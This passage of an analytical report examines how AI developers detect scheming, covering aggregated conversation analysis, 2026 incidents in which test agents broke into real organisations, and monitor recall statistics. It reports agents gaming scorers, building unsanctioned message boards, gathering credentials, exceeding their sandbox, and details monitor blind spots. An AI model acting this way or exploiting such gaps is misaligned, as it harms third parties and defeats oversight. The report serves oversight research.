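The disagreements were more useful. The classifiers often flagged job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

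The same comparison could help estimate how much a scheming monitor misses, but it works best when a group contains many cases.

### The pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic now calls its Clio tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies. Each study used a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. The samples came only from people on Free, Pro and Max plans, and the Claude Code users had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

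The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups. The Stanford researchers asked what work people bring to Claude and found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo. The Oxford researchers asked how people's feelings relate to Claude's behavior.

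METR asked how much time coding agents save and whether newer models save more. METR's earlier study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), defined a "time savings factor" as the estimated time for a task without AI divided by the time with AI. A task that would take three hours without AI and takes one hour with an agent has a factor of three. For the pilot, METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI to how long they actually took. The sampling window included a model release, so METR could compare usage before and after it.

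METR found, in preliminary results, that newer models give a significant speedup over older ones. It also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from a study of developers and found that the two were correlated.

Errors that would make a search for scheming unreliable can be acceptable in a productivity study. In its earlier study, METR checked 100 messages that its software had labeled as typed by a person and found no obvious mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 3% of such labels could still be wrong. An error rate of 3% would probably make little difference to an average, but it would produce 7,500 errors in 250,000 conversations.

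### No cases in 250,000 conversations

None of the research questions Anthropic describes was about scheming. But suppose a group had asked Claude to look for scheming in all 250,000 conversations, and it had found none. With perfect recall, the upper limit on the rate would be 3/250,000, or 1.2 in 100,000. With 50% recall, it would be 2.4 in 100,000.

If customers held 100 million conversations in the same period (an invented figure), a rate of 1.2 in 100,000 would mean 1,200 cases. The limit would also apply only to the kinds of users in the sample. If METR's sample was split evenly between the old model and the new one, each would have 125,000 conversations, so the limit for either would be 2.4 in 100,000 even with perfect recall.

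A larger sample needn't cost much. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, 100 million would cost about $49,000, though the estimate assumed fairly short conversations, and coding sessions can be much longer. If Claude answered "no" for all 100 million, the upper limit on the underlying rate would fall to 3 in 100 million. That limit holds only if the system would report a single "yes", which it may not do in a research run.

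### The minimum group size

A single unusual conversation can't form a group large enough to keep, so the system drops it or merges it with other small groups under a broader description, and no analyst sees it. Grouping therefore has effectively zero chance of detecting an isolated act, however large the sample.

A larger sample helps if the act recurs. Suppose the minimum for a group is 100 conversations. An act that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 2.5 times in a sample of 250,000, too few to form a group. In a sample of 25 million it would appear about 250 times, which could be enough. An act that has happened only once stays below the minimum even if the company processes every conversation.

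The table shows what researchers could conclude if a sample of 250,000 produced no group for some behavior. The minimums are invented, the limits are at 95% confidence, and the last column again assumes 100 million conversations in total.

| Minimum group size | Upper limit on the rate | Cases possible in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing hidden) | 1.2 in 100,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 6.3 in 100,000 | 6,300 |
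| 100 | 47 in 100,000 | 47,000 |
| 1,000 | 420 in 100,000 | 420,000 |

These limits are optimistic because they assume that Claude recognizes every case, that each case comes from a different account and that all the cases end up in one group. If the system groups conversations by what the user asked for, sabotage of a spreadsheet and sabotage of a website will probably go into different groups, each with an innocent name. If a model misbehaved in 5,000 conversations with one user, the system would still drop the group because it would fall below the minimum number of accounts.

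Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results. According to Anthropic, they couldn't identify anyone but did link one group to a popular open-source project. The company plans to raise the minimums substantially, which would make such links less likely. It would also move researchers further down the table.

Safety teams turn off the minimum, but a group's name and average concern rating are still unlikely to reveal a single act of scheming in a large group. In a group of 1,000 conversations, that act has only a 5% chance of being among the 50 summaries Claude reads to name the group, and one odd summary out of 50 probably won't change the name. If the other 999 conversations score 1 for concern and this one scores 5, the average is 1.004. The Clio paper acknowledges that the tool is not useful for finding "a single example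 of extreme misuse".

### Counting a stated attribute

Insights groups the answers to open-ended questions but counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. A researcher could ask, "Did the assistant take an action the user had not requested and conceal it?" and receive a count of each answer. This avoids scattering similar acts across groups. Anthropic recommends fixed categories over open-ended groups for measuring how common something is, partly because two runs on the same data produce different groups.

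The results can still hide small counts. Suppose Claude answers "yes" for three conversations out of 250,000 and the system hides any answer with fewer than 100 users. A reader who sees an exact count of 249,997 for "no" can work out that three are missing, and Anthropic acknowledges that readers can sometimes recover hidden counts this way. But if the results give percentages to one decimal place, "no" will appear as 100.0% whether there were three cases or 99. If a third answer, "unclear", also falls below the minimum, even a reader with exact counts can work out only the total for the two hidden answers.

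A missing "yes" therefore doesn't mean zero. Anthropic could distinguish "zero" from "fewer than 100" in its results, which would usually reveal little about any user and make an empty result much more informative.

False positives can also hide rare cases. If Claude wrongly answers "yes" in 0.1% of conversations, it will produce about 250 false cases. That count is large enough to publish, but the researchers couldn't pick out three real cases among them, because they can't read the transcripts. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to find fault when asked to look for it, and that group descriptions can label ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". To confirm a case, authorized staff would have to open the flagged conversations.

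Counts are much more reliable for common behavior that staff can check another way. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify sessions by type of work, then compared the labels with automatic records of code changes. More than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code contained such changes.

A similar check could catch some deception. If an agent tells a user that all tests passed, software could compare that claim with the recorded test results. No automatic record shows whether an agent had a hidden goal, but false claims about its actions would be a useful place to start looking for one.

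### Patterns that no single conversation reveals

Aggregated analysis is most valuable for finding new kinds of behavior, which transcript-by-transcript monitoring is worst at catching. A monitor with a fixed list of offenses may miss behavior that isn't on the list, but an analyst can notice a large group of similar conversations even if nobody thought to search for them. Anthropic used Clio after it released a model that could operate a computer, because staff knew they could not predict every risk.

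Aggregate analysis could help detect some forms of scheming. Suppose two accounting programs are equally good, and a model with a hidden goal recommends one of them 52% of the time. No single recommendation would look suspicious. But in 10,000 independent conversations, the favored program would receive about 5,200 recommendations instead of the expected 5,000, a difference four times the typical random variation. Counting recommendations would reveal the bias without anyone reading a conversation. Ordinary bias in the training data could produce the same result, so staff would still have to investigate why the model favored that program.

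## Incidents of 2026 that were found late or by others

Several times in 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking skills broke into the computer systems of real organizations. The developers learned of the break-ins days or months later. The table lists these incidents from longest delay to shortest, along with one in which an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files.

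| What happened | When | When the developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | 6 to 8 months |
| The earliest of three more break-ins by Claude models | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days |

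Monitoring can be much faster than this. In the case OpenAI disclosed in September, its system flagged an agent within 15 minutes. But during the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins, no AI monitor was reading the agents' work as it happened.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. It cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

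On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. By 20 July they had concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. The alert was about actions the agents had taken against OpenAI, and those actions played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to make the connection, although Hugging Face's investigation had already found an OpenAI address.

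OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to act, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as signs it missed or failed to act on:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Agents had built the board on a shared software service during training runs.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and to the message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
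- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked out the shared service, staff found that somebody had taken control of it. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

A new message board appeared on 8 July. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood that the first one existed or why it mattered.

In June, a tool flagged the activity, and the people who reviewed it correctly worked out much of what was happening but judged that it could continue. Better coverage or a more sensitive monitor would not have helped at that point.

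Monitors that read the agents' reasoning might still have made the danger clearer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That result probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behavior. Staff would also have had to take the page more seriously than they took the June alert. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

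### Seven hundred chances to notice

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes evaluations that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

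With so many agents involved, even sparse monitoring would probably have found something. If OpenAI had read a random 0.5% of the agents' transcripts with perfect recall, the chance of including at least one of the 700 attackers would have been

1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

It would have been about 83% at 50% recall, assuming independent detections. But the monitor could not have prevented anything unless it read the transcripts while the agents were still running.

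The Medicare case involved a single agent and took longer to discover. On 18 June, the agent opened the files, which belong to Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had been investigating the later Hugging Face incident for at least 12 days when it learned of this one.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, notified the affected organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

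All three incidents took place in test environments from Irregular, an outside company. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because the environments were misconfigured.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. An internal research model compromised a third company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

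The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The public registry that hosted Mythos 5's package removed it automatically after about an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic.

Anthropic took up to three months to find the incidents because it had not read the transcripts it already had. Once it searched them, it found the incidents in a day. Its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and in August it did not give the sampling rate. Casar (2026), a letter from a US congressman to Anthropic's chief executive, argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be slightly too strong, since a sample could eventually have included one of them, but this was unlikely unless the sample was large.

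Reading the transcripts might not have been enough either. Anthropic later ran its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, on the three incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behavior reliably. Both tests used incidents that Anthropic already knew about.

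### What the 141,006 runs were

In its July announcement, Anthropic says that it found the three incidents after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs that it believed could have given Claude internet access. The figure is not a count of runs in which Claude actually went online. Casar complains that Anthropic has not said which period, models or types of evaluation it covers.

The fourth incident came from a separate set of transcripts, not from these runs. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set from runs with internet access that their July search had missed. They scanned it and found the January break-in. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also describes a separate batch of transcripts. The July review missed a case it was meant to find because it did not include the transcript, so the miss is not evidence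 of how well the scan recognized break-ins in the transcripts it did cover.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.2. The incidents involved six runs, or 4.3 per 100,000. The incident count is the safer basis for an interval because the four Opus 4.7 runs came from the same test, with the same misleading company name, and were hardly independent. The January case can't be included in either rate unless the number of runs in the batch that Anthropic missed is known.

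After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including subagents' logs, training environments and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass kept the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, but it does not rule out milder ones.

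Anthropic had already found all four incidents with much smaller searches and ran this one to check for more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead presents it as the search needed to find the four.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of 0.8 in 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the rate from the July review. The rate is lower because of what was counted, not because the models became safer. The 481 million transcripts include a huge number in which Claude had no opportunity to break into anything, and some tasks may be counted more than once because subagents have their own logs.

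The large search caught all four known cases, but that result is consistent with a true recall as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The 47% figure is generous, because Anthropic designed the search after studying those cases. A first pass that looks for internet access would also discard a transcript in which a model quietly sabotaged something inside its test environment.

### Would a small sample have found them?

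Anthropic samples calls in some of its internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%. If it had instead chosen a random 0.2% of the 141,006 evaluation runs and read them in full, it would have read about 282. Had each incident taken up a single run, the chance of including any of the three would have been

1 − 0.998³ ≈ 0.6%

Because the incidents took up six runs, the company would have had about a 1.2% chance of finding any of them by checking 282 runs. If it had found none, it could have concluded by the rule of three only that fewer than about 1.1% of runs contained a break-in. That limit would have been correct, but it is about 250 times the rate that the full review found.

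Anthropic would have had to read 11% of all runs for an even chance of including at least one of the six, and 39% for a 95% chance. Even at 39%, it would have had only about a 13% chance of finding all three incidents.

Sampling individual calls would have included these runs more often, because each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, but the sampled calls might not have shown the break-in.

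Random sampling is a poor way to find such rare events when the company can predict where they will occur. Anthropic found these by selecting runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and checking network records might have found them even sooner. As the January case shows, the weakness of this approach is that the company has to know which runs had access.

### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, closely examined 122 runs in July and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of them. That is 8.2% (95% interval roughly 4% to 15%), about 1,900 times the rate of affected runs in Anthropic's July review.

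The two rates count different things. AISI's category of unsanctioned actions may include behavior much milder than a break-in. Close examination also finds more than a quick scan of 141,006 transcripts. If AISI chose those runs because something already looked wrong, the rate among all its runs would be lower.

AISI's 8.2% rate can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, because the test combined several conditions that rarely occur together. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, and the task was to attack something. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Applying the rate to 10 million customer conversations would predict unsanctioned actions in 820,000 of them, even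 though in most customer conversations the model has no reason to attack anything and often no means of doing so.

Other results show that the rate of misbehavior depends strongly on conditions. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic built a simulated test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

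These rates may be more relevant to some internal agents than to customers' chats, because an agent working on a developer's own research may also have a long task, broad access and an obstacle in its way. But to estimate a rate for those agents from the 8% or 80% in a test, we would need to know how often they meet similar conditions.

### Clean records with break-ins in the logs

In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic's February Risk Report said that the company had seen no viable attempt at the kinds of harm being assessed. That statement may still be correct, because Anthropic doesn't regard the incident as such an attempt. But nobody had read the transcript by then, so the company could not have considered the incident before reaching its conclusion.

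Similarly, on 22 July Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no Claude model breaking into a real organization during its evaluations, even though its records contained at least four such incidents, in seven runs.

Both developers' gaps were mainly in evaluation and training traffic, which their published coverage figures for internal agents left out. However, the deleted computing jobs at Anthropic show that everyday internal work can also go unrecorded. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that serious acts can go unnoticed in poorly covered traffic, but weaker evidence that the same happens where monitors cover nearly everything.

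Long delays also weaken recent clean records. Suppose incidents occur at a steady rate and each is equally likely to be discovered at any time in the following six months. At the end of a six-month period, the company will have discovered only about half of the incidents from that period that it will eventually find. A clean record at that point is only as strong evidence as one from a system with half the recall, so the upper limit on the incident rate doubles. A company can partly solve this by stating the period its count covers and the date it last searched, then updating the count later.

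Rules that require companies to report incidents don't remove the problem because, as The Next Web points out, the duty to report begins only when a company knows that an incident has happened.

### Was any of it scheming?

The investigators mostly describe models that went much too far in trying to complete their tasks. Whether this is scheming depends on what the models were trying to hide and from whom.

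OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to four patterns in agents' behavior: seeking high scores by unintended means, continuing when tasks seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI says that a main reason the agents attacked Hugging Face was to look for solutions online. METR found that they did it mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They had worked out what answers to submit but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not help them.

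These agents come close to the broader definition of scheming, which requires only a hidden, unintended goal. They knew that the attack was outside their task, and at least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own work. But in every case METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. They also wrote this reasoning where OpenAI could read it, which agents hiding from OpenAI would be unlikely to do. Still, developers rely on scorers to evaluate their models, so a model that will deceive a scorer to get a better result is willing to deceive its developer's instruments.

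The stricter definition also requires a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group, which looks like seeking power. But they were collected to pass a test, and there is little sign that the group planned to use them afterwards.

The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis. In one case, an agent gave an innocent-sounding description of a malicious change it had proposed to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR also warns that its account of the agents' motives may be too charitable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned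 Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

In July, Anthropic said that its own incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. It now describes the faults as recklessness and reasoning biased toward whatever conclusion let the model continue.

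The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript after changing the evidence it saw. When the changes made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown single results from the incident, without the preceding history, were also much more likely to recognize a real system.

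Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model attacked much less often. The internal research model stopped on its own in the actual incident but kept going in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. If that is right, none of its incidents was scheming under either definition. This is in doubt mainly because Mythos 5 may not have believed what it wrote about the simulation. It more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and analysis of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. If it misstated its beliefs in its own reasoning,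 it was hiding something, even if its only goal was to finish the exercise.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods, which could help show whether Mythos 5 reasons this way elsewhere.

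## How often monitors catch what they read

A monitor can read a transcript and still miss what is wrong with it, as Anthropic's offline monitors did with the Mythos 5 break-in. A company with no confirmed cases of scheming has to measure its monitors' recall for scheming on synthetic transcripts.

### Testing with synthetic transcripts

GovAI examined how Anthropic and OpenAI use these transcripts to test the monitors that watch their internal agents. Staff know which transcripts contain an attack, so they can calculate recall directly, even for acts no model has yet committed.

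GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from what that company has published. OpenAI's comparison with employee reports gives little information about subtle cases. Anthropic's figures mostly cover only the steps up to the monitor's flag. The main exception is the small test in which Anthropic's second stage surfaced four of five simulated attacks, but it didn't measure whether reviewers would recognize them.

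An invented example shows how much the later stages matter. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of attacks. Filters keep 40% of the flagged attacks, a summarizer ranks half of those high enough for a person to read, and reviewers recognize 80% of the attacks they read:

0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.152

Only about 15% of attacks end in a confirmed report. If the company reads all its traffic and has a clean record, that record is consistent with 18 undetected acts. A reader who takes the published 95% as the recall will conclude that at most one act escaped detection. Raising the monitor's flag rate to 99% would increase the 15% only to 16%, while filters that kept 80% of flagged attacks would double it to 30%.

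GovAI's five recommendations would give outsiders the real numbers for this calculation. Companies should:

1. Report the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the fraction of those attacks that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
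5. Make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a misaligned model might really attempt.

Multiplying the first three fractions gives the probability of detecting a synthetic attack. The delay matters because a report can come too late to prevent harm, for example if the company has already trained a new model on corrupted data. The fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow, but if it isn't followed, the other numbers may not apply to real scheming.

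Testing the reviewers would take fairly little work. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. If the company added two synthetic attacks each week without telling them, they would see 104 in a year. If they caught all 104, the company could be 95% confident that they recognize at least 97% of attacks of that kind.

### Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview

Anthropic published test results for both of its internal monitors in the April 2026 update on Mythos Preview. The table gives the main results for the monitors in use at the time. These results all concern the first stage, where a monitor decides whether to raise a flag.

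| Test material | Monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three models trained to sabotage Anthropic | Completion only | 3 of 3 |
| SHADE-Arena reasoning, selected for stealth | Completion only | 96% |
| Synthetic reasoning about high-stakes actions | Completion only | 72% |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | Prompt and completion | 100% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 successful attacks | Prompt and completion | 93% |
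| MonitorBench Hard, 20 cases | Prompt and completion | 87% |
| Attacks from an internal exercise | Prompt and completion | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts showing reckless behavior or security risks | Prompt and completion | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | Completion only | 1.2% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | Prompt and completion | 1% |

SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench both give an agent an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. Anthropic considers Minimal-LinuxBench, which it hasn't published, closer to how its own staff use agents.

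The 72% comes from single completions by a model that staff had told to play a misaligned character. The monitor sometimes missed cases where the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic would like to catch the clearer of these cases. But they are less serious than harmful actions a model carries out, so 72% may understate recall for the most serious acts.

The last two rows show the false alarms that came with this recall. An earlier version of the prompt-and-completion monitor flagged only 0.3% of traffic. After Anthropic had the monitor reason before answering, its recall on Minimal-LinuxBench rose from 70% to 93%, but its flags on ordinary traffic roughly tripled.

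More flags can cancel out better recall if reviewers have no more time to read them. Suppose the second stage originally kept 80% of real attacks, but keeps only 60% when there are three times as many flags and reviewers can still read only the same number. The share of attacks reaching a person would be 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% before the change and 0.93 × 0.60 = 56% after it. Anthropic's published tests can't show whether anything like this happened, because the company tested the second stage with only five transcripts.

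The seven internal transcripts are especially valuable because they show the sort of dangerous actions Mythos Preview took in real use, and people had often noticed those actions without the monitor's help. The new version of the monitor caught five of the seven, and the old version caught six. A difference of one case could easily be chance, but improvements on synthetic tests would be more convincing if the new version had also caught more of the real cases.

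Monitors also do worse on long records. On MonitorBench Hard, recall fell from 87% to 63% when the record began with 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) of harmless activity. This is a concern for agents that work for hours, since few people will read their records in full to check the monitor's verdict. Anthropic reports that some attempts designed to avoid detection nearly always succeeded, though it thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to devise them without inside knowledge.

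Anthropic tested a component of its training monitoring separately on examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. About 90% of the hacks triggered flags often enough for Anthropic to rate them as severe issues. The share of individual acts caught could be lower, because a monitor that flags only one case in ten still raises many flags if a model repeats a hack thousands of times.

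### What a small test can show

Several of these tests used so few cases that a perfect score means much less than it seems to. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the lowest recall, s, that is reasonably consistent with catching all n independent cases is:

s = 0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor catches three out of three sabotaging models, the 95% lower confidence bound on its catch rate is about 37%, because a monitor with that rate would still catch all three about one time in 20. Catching five out of five raises the lower bound to 55%.

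The same approach works when the monitor misses some cases. If it catches 64 of 69 attacks (93%), the lower bound on its recall is about 85%. For the seven internal transcripts, the observed recall is 71%, but the lower bound is 34%. If the monitor read all the activity and nothing was detected, as many as two acts could have been missed at 71% recall, and as many as seven at 34%. These numbers also assume that the second stage and the reviewers make no mistakes.

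A company needs 29 cases with no misses to show that recall is at least 90%, and 299 to show that it is at least 99%. As with clustered traffic, near-copies of one case provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

### A blind audit of three saboteurs

The three sabotaging models in the first row of the table come from an experiment in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested the audit Anthropic performs on new models before release, using models whose goals the researchers knew.

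Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and included two benign models for comparison. An automated auditing agent tested the five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. He gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company, and each benign model less than 50%.

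Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always recognized sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two models, but it lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarized thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behavior. The researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Anthropic's monitoring could lose evidence similarly, because its second stage also uses layers of summaries to decide what people see. However, all five models in the experiment, including the benign ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues found that the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if they had compared the saboteurs with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

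These samples are too small to establish how much a human adds. One success out of three is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and clearing both benign models is consistent with a process that wrongly accuses up to 78% of benign models. There is better evidence that people matter, because Treutlein and colleagues could trace where the automated auditor lost the sabotage it had already found.

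An audit's success against saboteurs that don't hide also doesn't show how well it would detect ones that do. According to the April update, Anthropic's audit in a more recent exercise missed a model that misbehaved only under conditions the audit hadn't created, but the company's monitors detected the model's harmful behavior. So monitoring can catch some models that an audit misses, if it covers the traffic in which they misbehave.

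### What reading the chain of thought adds

A monitor that sees only an agent's actions has to infer why the agent took them. An agent that deletes a test, for example, may have judged the test obsolete or wanted to hide a failure, and its chain of thought may show which.

OpenAI measured this advantage in December 2025 with the 13 evaluations and 24 environments mentioned earlier. They fall into three types:

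- Intervention evaluations change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell why the agent's behavior changed.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires particular theorems, and ask whether a monitor can tell which steps the agent took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use a result that testers can verify, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task, and ask whether a monitor can predict it.

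OpenAI scored monitors with G-mean², which multiplies recall by the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. The measure works well for comparing models, but it barely changes with differences in false alarms that matter a great deal in production. At 90% recall, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases scores 0.891, and one that wrongly flags 0.1% scores 0.899, although the first gives reviewers ten times as many false alarms.

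Most of the leading reasoning models OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor, generally more so when they reasoned for longer. Scores were very low on one evaluation, which tested whether a model's reasoning shows that it is trying to please the user. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning did not seem to make the models much harder to monitor, but OpenAI warned that larger runs might.

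OpenAI found that developers can also make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model can come close to a larger model's performance, but it needs more computing power. Asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done, then reading the reasoning behind its answers, also helped. A company could do this only for suspicious cases to limit the extra computing.

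A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the Mythos 5 break-in. The offline monitoring flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's monitors flagged roughly 1% of ordinary internal traffic in April, so monitoring that could read the reasoning flagged a real break-in hardly more often than normal activity. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would be a sensible precaution, though it would also add false alarms.

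The value of reading the chain of thought also depends on the model. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding secret reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

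OpenAI also reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better aligned, which is probably right, because its other alignment tests also found improvement. But the drop in monitorability makes the flag count harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80% of the cases, producing 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40%. To tell which happened, OpenAI needs tests that check what a model did without relying on its reasoning.

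### From synthetic cases to real ones

Griffin and colleagues show how much a recall figure can depend on who builds the test. They studied a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production. It ran on GPT-5.4, the model that monitored OpenAI's coding agents in March. They kept the tasks the same and changed only how they produced the harmful transcripts.

This monitor missed at most 0.5% of attacks when testers used two sets of instructions written before they had access to it. With more effort and other methods, they raised the share missed to as much as 23%, although none of the methods used feedback from the monitor. They made little progress with their improved methods for several weeks, so testers with a shorter deadline might have reported that the monitor caught nearly everything.

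The monitor's average miss rate also concealed wide variation between tasks. Among the hardest transcripts, it missed about 74% of the attacks on one task and none on two others. In a second test environment, the monitor did better overall, and its highest miss rate was about 16%.

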